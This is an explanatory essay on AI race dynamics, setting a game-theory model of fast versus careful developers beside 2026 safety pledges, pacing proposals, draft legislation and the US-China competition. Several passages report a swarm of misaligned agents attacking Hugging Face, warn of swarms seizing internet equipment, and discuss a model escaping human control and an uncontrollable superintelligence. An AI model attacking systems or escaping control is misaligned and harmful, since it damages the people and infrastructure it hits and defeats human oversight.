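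A fast developer with a careful rival wins 80 per cent of the time. On average it collects 0.8(1 − q) from the prize and loses 0.8q × 2 from catastrophes, which comes to 0.8 − 2.4q. The same method gives the other results:

| Developer's choice | Rival goes carefully | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.2 − 1.6q |
| Fast | 0.8 − 2.4q | 0.5 − 2.5q |

If the rival is careful, going fast pays when q is below 12.5 per cent. If the rival is fast, going fast pays when q is below about 33 per cent. This leaves three possibilities:

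- **Below 12.5 per cent**, a developer does best to go fast whatever its rival does. Two such developers both race, although both would do better if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
- **Between 12.5 and 33 per cent**, a developer does best to copy its rival. Two careful developers have no reason to speed up, and two fast ones have no reason to slow down.
- **Above 33 per cent**, a developer does best to be careful whatever its rival does.

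Suppose an optimistic developer believes that q is 5 per cent and a worried one believes it is 25 per cent. The optimist goes fast. The worried developer would be careful if its rival were, but against a fast rival it expects −0.125 from racing and −0.2 from being careful. It estimates that racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 25 per cent, but also raises its own chance of collecting the prize from 20 to 37.5 per cent. So it races, even though it expects a worse result than if nobody had built the AI.

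The least worried developer therefore sets the pace. Further warnings would help if they raised the optimist's estimate from 5 to 15 per cent, because both developers would then prefer to be careful as long as the other was. They would not help if they only raised the worried developer's estimate from 25 to 30 per cent.

Developers would still have to trust each other. A developer that puts the danger at 25 per cent should go carefully if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. If it puts the danger at 15 per cent, it needs to be about 73 per cent confident that its rival will go carefully too. Independent inspectors could provide some of that confidence.

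The optimist would race even against a rival certain to be careful, so trust alone would not slow it down. But if the law penalised any developer that went fast by slightly more than a quarter of the prize's value, the optimist would do best to be careful whatever its rival did.

### What the game leaves out

The result depends heavily on how much each developer would lose in a catastrophe. If each lost 10 instead of 2, the two thresholds would fall to about 3.4 and 12 per cent, and the optimist would no longer race against a careful rival. The game also leaves out the public, who would suffer in a catastrophe without receiving any of the prize, so even a developer that chose well for itself could impose far too much risk on other people.

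Speed may also help less than the game assumes, since unsafe systems can fail to work or drive customers away. Commenters on the LessWrong page *AI arms race* make this point about Armstrong and colleagues' model and suggest adding a government regulator. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 65 per cent of the time, the thresholds would fall to 7.7 and 12.5 per cent. The worried developer would then be careful even when competing against the optimist.

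The game has only two developers, who race once and have fixed beliefs. Real companies release models every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time, which makes cooperation easier. But there are more than two of them, and a company that wants to race has a motive to believe that racing is safe.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic once promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would stop developing any model that crossed certain thresholds of danger until it had adequate safeguards. The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea behind such policies and later joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy was meant partly to motivate work on safeguards. A company that can't train its next model without them will try very hard to build them,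 if only to avoid embarrassment.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version without that pledge. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes it does not lead its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In terms of the game, Anthropic stopped promising to be careful and reserved the right to copy its rivals. The change also fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

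Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The game as described doesn't support this. If q is 25 per cent and both developers race, the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent. If one of them slows down, the chance falls to 20 per cent, because the careful developer sometimes wins.

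Anthropic's argument works if Anthropic is safer than its rival when both rush. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if Anthropic rushes and wins, and 25 per cent if its rival does. If both rush and are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 17.5 per cent. If only Anthropic slows down, the risk rises to 20 per cent because its more dangerous rival usually wins. Anthropic may be right that it is safer, but any developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

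*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, gives the new policy qualified approval. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It also notes that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also welcomes the honesty, but argues that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes coordination between laboratories harder. The game supports his point about coordination, since developers who see a moderate danger need a lot of confidence in one another before they slow down.

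A year earlier, OpenAI had made its safeguards partly conditional on its rivals'. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI set four conditions for doing so. It would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's.

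These conditions are better than silent imitation because a public announcement gives critics a chance to object. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. If several companies had clauses like this, each could cite another's lower standard as a reason to lower its own. Armstrong and colleagues describe this pattern, in which each team cuts safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

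### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several companies said publicly that the race had become too fast. Employees of the leading developers had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei echoed its title in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that two things had convinced him: AI was speeding up AI development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

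Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. He does not want training to stop. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

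Amodei's plan has three parts. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The evaluators matter most, because without them no company could tell whether its rivals were keeping their commitments. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they make.

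Sam Altman agreed that developers should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance would not be enough in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing even when it knows the other will be careful. Martin's description is closer to the middle range of the game, in which each developer copies the other. Inspectors could solve that problem, while a true prisoner's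 dilemma needs penalties as well.

Investors make slowing down harder. Martin notes that AI companies' shares fell after the calls for restraint, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the others. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of its Muse model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in August he had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation". He is right that a company can act without waiting for an agreement, but Meta's delay doesn't restrain a less worried rival. By November, Zuckerberg too was asking other laboratories to hold back.

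OpenAI also acted alone in September, the month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It says this came "at a real competitive cost", though it gives no figure. The pause is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the game, in which competitive pressure always prevails over caution. However, OpenAI had just seen its own agents attack another company, so it had stronger reasons to stop than a developer whose models had caused no visible trouble. It now complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

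On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It can't deter a developer that expects to gain by breaking it. But it could help companies that would be careful if they trusted one another, provided the auditors are independent and rivals learn of the auditors' findings.

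### Making care pay

Amodei has a theory of how one company can improve the others, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives an example from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

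If a careful developer attracts staff and sales that a reckless one loses, speed becomes less of an advantage. But competitors will mostly copy precautions that job candidates and customers notice, rather than protection against rare disasters.

Amodei admits to a tension in the theory, because a leading company has more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, as he believes they are. He points out that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts this but thinks it works less well. Mowshowitz also worries that applicants may praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters.

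### Six weeks and fourteen days

The second essay appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

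Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, and a rival that kept going would end up with models able to handle tasks roughly a quarter longer. That is a real but not enormous sacrifice. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued at Anthropic, which will recover part of the lost time. But Anthropic moved dozens of engineers who were improving its models' abilities onto work such as security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

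Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides when the work is good enough to resume. It also reports that Anthropic had already listed the delay as a risk to investors in its flotation prospectus on 26 October. The blogger accepts that the delay probably happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties. Anthropic meanwhile released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day the essay came out, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

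Google, by contrast, has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September one of its employees, Logan Kilpatrick, had said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The releases show that Anthropic's delay did not lead every competitor to wait, but they don't prove that Google was careless, because it may have tested the models well.

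Anthropic has also started experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod that slows a nuclear reaction.

A fixed wait before a new model can help build its successor matters more as research speeds up. A 14-day wait would allow this at most 26 times a year, a 60-day wait about six times, and a 90-day wait about four. Major models now arrive months apart, so a 14-day wait hardly slows anyone down. But if AI ever began to improve itself every few weeks, a 60-day wait would stop the improvements from coming faster and faster.

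There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up research. According to Tech Trenches, METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought around 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

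The exemption for safety work will be difficult to police, because if a new model finds a better way to monitor other models, the same technique may also make those models more useful. Anthropic currently decides for itself which work counts as safety. Amodei suggests that an evaluator inside the company could decide instead.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough, and he sets out five principles for an American law. UA.News describes them in more detail:

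1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a model's risks before each training run and before using it internally, not just before release, and would report serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. A regulator could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous.
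3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts with the same access as employees would check that companies followed the rules.
4. **A speed limit.** The 60-to-90-day wait would apply to significantly more powerful models, and an agency could extend it.
5. **Pacing.** The law would either cap the computing power that companies spend on new capabilities or ban them from training and deploying models above certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the ban, with a regulator setting the thresholds.

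In terms of the game, the evaluators would tell worried developers whether their rivals were being careful, and a regulator with the power to block a release could make racing unprofitable for the optimists. OpenAI called for shared standards but did not specify what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Would the rules protect the leaders?

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar charge against the new essay. He says rules that only a company with a large legal team can follow would let the established laboratories write the rules and shut everyone else out.

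Compliance costs tend to burden small companies more. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company earning $50 billion but 10 per cent from one earning $500 million. Tech Trenches argues that a laboratory trying to catch up with the leaders would face the same tests and inspectors with far less money.

However, the law Amodei wants would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups. A company that can pay to train a frontier model can probably afford evaluators too. If the waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, it may even help challengers, who can catch up while the leader waits.

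UA.News quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok in reply to the critics. He argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. This fairly describes the debate so far, but agencies write the detailed rules later, when fewer people are watching.

Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better evidence than its essays do. In October Politico reported on a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and the text soon leaked. Tech Trenches reports that only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic then promised to revise the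 language on state laws. In the November essay Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued. A company trying to escape tougher rules would not want a federal law like that, but Amodei names neither a bill nor a sponsor.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but asks why the company winning the race should decide how fast it goes. Amodei partly agrees, and has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Le Pogam replies that officials need watching too, and that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulator who could switch it off. This is a good argument for letting companies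 appeal to the courts and making a regulator explain its decisions, but a weaker one for having no regulator, since the companies would then make the same decisions with even less scrutiny.

People who warn of regulatory capture and people who fear a catastrophe may both be right. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer competitors make a disaster less likely, so a rule that shut out newcomers could make AI safer while making the leaders richer. It would also give a few companies more power over everyone else, a harm the model doesn't include. Legislators could limit that harm by basing thresholds on what an AI system can do and how well its safeguards work, so that a newcomer with a safer method could meet them without a legal department like the leaders'.

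## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

An American law limiting the pace of AI development would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not their competitors in China. Many American officials consider this a decisive objection to slowing down. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". 80,000 Hours, a non-profit concerned about AI risk, quotes the remark to criticise it. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November, Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, he said that "whoever wins SI wins", using SI,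 short for super intelligence, to mean AI.

Amodei wants to slow down but accepts much of this argument. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he called the claim that China would jump ahead "absolutely correct". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he writes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, or developers linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as long as possible, so that American companies can use the time to work on safety.

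The argument against slowing down has four premises:

- The American lead is small.
- Chinese developers would carry on at about the same speed if American ones slowed down.
- Whoever gets there first will have a lasting advantage.
- An AI built by China would be worse than one built by America in a hurry.

Sacks and Trump disagree about the first premise. Trump puts the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and wants to keep it. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. No lead of any size could justify slowing down if a small lead is a reason to hurry and a large one is something to protect.

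### How large is the lead?

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best Chinese models have reached a given score an average of seven months after the best American ones, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Britain's AISI, which compared models only on hacking and related tasks, found a gap of four to seven months for models that anyone can download, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

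Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, found that the performance gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Both results can be right, because a model can score only slightly below another and still be months behind it.

The lead seems to have grown since then. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on another combined index and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It also reported that the gap could widen to nine months.

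As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all the estimates in months measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know how long Chinese developers would take to reach today's American level. That could take much longer than seven months if they have been relying on American work to keep up.

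### Riding behind the leader

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an estimate of how much Chinese developers rely on "drafting", or keeping up with less effort by following close behind the leaders, as cyclists do to face less wind. They do this mainly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, pick up ideas from published research, or steal secrets.

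The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole, meaning all the ways of following American work, is worth slightly more than distillation. It concludes that China is about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

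These figures may understate the lead, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release and American companies often use their best models internally for months beforehand. ChinaTalk thinks this adds about two months.

Distillation can help. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a study in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it learned from 800,000 examples produced by a larger model. Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

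It is harder to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only so much and that Chinese developers have made real innovations, citing their published research. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the benefit of the distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed was very mixed. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from a new design. The computing figure is also uncertain, since AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses an American advantage of about five times, not 16.

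Even so, copying rivals is a poor way to overtake them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with little computing power to keep up: make discoveries faster than its richer rivals, repeat their discoveries, or learn from their models. Only the first could put it ahead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because doing so could help it catch up but it would then struggle to get ahead.

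### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. In the first, the government limits what developers can use to build new models, such as computing power or AI that does AI research. In the second, developers keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it.

Limits on computing power shorten the lead less than people might expect, because each step up in ability takes several times as much computing as the one before. On the Institute for Progress's figures, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, or 3.25 months for each of its four doublings. The table applies that rate to some possible changes, assuming drafting is still worth 6.5 months. The fourth and fifth rows use the institute's estimate that rented and smuggled chips supply about 45 per cent of China's computing power.

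| | American advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead with drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| American developers use half their computing | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
| American developers use a quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | None |
| Chinese developers lose rented and smuggled chips | 29 times | 15.8 months | 9.3 months |
| They lose those chips and Americans use half | 15 times | 12.6 months | 6.1 months |

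This arithmetic is rough, but it supports ChinaTalk's view that input limits would erase a good part of the lead, though not necessarily all of it. It also shows that limits can go too far, since closing off China's foreign supply could roughly make up for halving American computing but not for cutting it by three-quarters.

If American companies instead delay releasing their models for six more months, Chinese developers have to wait six more months for anything new to copy, while research inside the American companies continues. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen.

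But this second kind of slowdown reduces the danger less. ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing, since AI's abilities would grow as fast as before. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July mostly ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack. Delaying release would be more useful against dangers that begin when the public gets a model, such as criminals using it to find security flaws.

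A complete halt would put the American lead at greater risk than either of ChinaTalk's scenarios. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can keep up with the boat but never overtake it. If American developers stopped, though, a Chinese company could continue on its own. It would probably progress more slowly without new American models to learn from, but it would eventually get ahead.

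Many safety rules would hardly slow anyone down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists the main American proposals, which include publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. If these used 1 per cent of a company's computing power, the company would lose about a day and a half at the rate used in the table, a delay that even someone who thinks every month matters could accept.

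### Chips and copies

Chinese companies have found many ways around American limits on chips. 80,000 Hours describes smugglers who relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand. Chinese companies also bought more than a million graphics cards this year that fell just below the legal limits. Renting chips is the largest channel. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and fly home with it.

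Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already renting it to them have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have made distillation harder.

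The largest Chinese companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and others may find middlemen in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. China's own chips are improving but remain scarce. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing a type of fast memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, and only a fifth of its output is usable. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can support long training runs.

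People who say America can't afford to slow down have not always tried to close these channels. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he advised Trump. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, argues that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology. That is possible, but selling a competitor the chips it lacks is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts.

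American companies also face a trade-off when they stop the copying. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects people to find ways around them. If the defences last, Chinese developers will fall further behind, which weakens the first premise. But an American slowdown will then do less to slow them, because they will no longer be relying on copying, and this strengthens the second premise.

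Chinese companies release most of their best models openly, and nobody can recall a model released that way. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of Zhipu predicts a Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, while an American think tank expects one in February 2027. If that model is open, keeping American models from the public will only delay public access to such capabilities. The delay may still be valuable if people use it to repair the systems that such models could be used to attack.

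### Would China carry on regardless?

Chinese regulators have already shown that they can delay AI models, though so far mainly to protect the government's control over information. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while the government wrote rules and worked through its first approvals. Companies still have to run many tests before a release, but these mostly check whether a model follows China's censorship rules.

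Chinese companies have published little about other dangers. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) cites an analysis that found safety reports for only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. She thinks this is changing. Tencent recently published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of extreme risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed.

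Officials have moved in the same direction. Beijing's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, explicitly includes the risk of losing control of AI, and the government plans a law covering every stage of an AI system's life. According to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, regulators have reportedly discussed limits on sending model weights abroad. Such limits could reduce the danger from open models, though regulators might want them only to protect Chinese technology.

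China might still not match an American slowdown. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, says self-improving AI will require international cooperation. But when Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would equal Anthropic's best public model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". He wants to catch up as well as cooperate, much as Amodei wants to slow down while keeping the lead. The recent measures make it harder to claim that Chinese developers ignore safety, but they are too new to show what those developers would do if caution put them further behind.

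### What does the winner get?

In 2025 Sacks said winning the AI race would keep America the dominant power of the 21st century, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. But if Chinese developers stay seven months behind, getting there first would give the United States a seven-month advantage. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and could not prevent the Soviets from getting one.

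A seven-month lead would be worth more if AI began to improve itself rapidly. When the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, the leader's models can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the follower's. If that length doubled every month, they could handle tasks 128 times as long. Sacks's claim is therefore most plausible if there is an intelligence explosion, which is also when developers would have the least time to check what they were building. Even then, it is uncertain whether greater intelligence would bring decisive power.

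The US and China may not be aiming for the same thing. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) finds that the idea of a race oversimplifies their strategies. American companies lead in large models and agents, while China leads in AI for physical machines and wants a chip industry that doesn't depend on other countries.

The fourth premise is about who would use AI worse. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and points to China's high-tech surveillance. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that how a government treats its own citizens doesn't show that it threatens other countries. This is true, but Chinese citizens are about a sixth of humanity and their freedom matters too. A better objection is that an American lead would not protect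 them by itself, because a government can spy on its people with AI that is seven months out of date. America would have to use its lead to stop China. Amodei also ranks AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, which is a reason to be wary of an American winner as well.

### Is there a prize at all?

How much these premises matter depends on whether people could control a superintelligence. Suppose someone values a superintelligence under American control at 100, one under Chinese control at 20 and one that nobody controls at 0. If they think each country would have a 90 per cent chance of controlling its superintelligence, an American one is worth 90 to them and a Chinese one 18, so they would accept a lot of risk to make sure America won. If they think the chance is only 1 per cent, the figures are 1 and 0.2, and it hardly matters to them who wins.

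People who fear extinction and people who want dominance can agree about China's government and still draw opposite conclusions about slowing down, because they disagree about whether the builders of a superintelligence would stay in charge of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would kill everyone, including the citizens of the country that built it, so no country should want to be first. Someone who expects the builders to stay in charge sees superintelligence as an enormous prize, and letting a rival get it first as a serious danger.

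Between these extremes, hurrying can be worthwhile. With the same values, a rushed American superintelligence with a 50 per cent chance of staying under control is worth 50, far more than a careful Chinese one. Rushing becomes the worse choice only when that chance falls below 18 per cent. But a developer rarely faces a straight choice between the two. If hurrying barely changes who builds superintelligence first, it adds danger for very little benefit.

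A government that believed superintelligence was uncontrollable would have a selfish reason not to build it, whatever it thought of its rivals. Thorbecke notes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats from AI as American fearmongering, but adds that the Communist Party is so concerned with control that it has little reason to let machines act on their own if they could weaken its power. Convincing the American and Chinese governments of the danger might therefore slow a race more than getting them to trust each other.

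### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026, Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two sides would meet by November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue", according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The countries agreed to discuss risks and benefits, but neither promised to slow down.

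By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun. In remarks carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said that the incident channel was still being set up and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo explains that for the channel to work, both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree which ones to share. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Chan gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not reveal whether either was secretly training a more dangerous model.

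Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on overseas computing took effect. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. China's news agency said only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Thorbecke calls the military agreement "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

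The chip rules make Amodei's plan easier in one way, because a larger lead would give American developers more time to slow down. But they also make it harder, because China has little reason to pause if it expects America to use every pause to pull further ahead. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate against the new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
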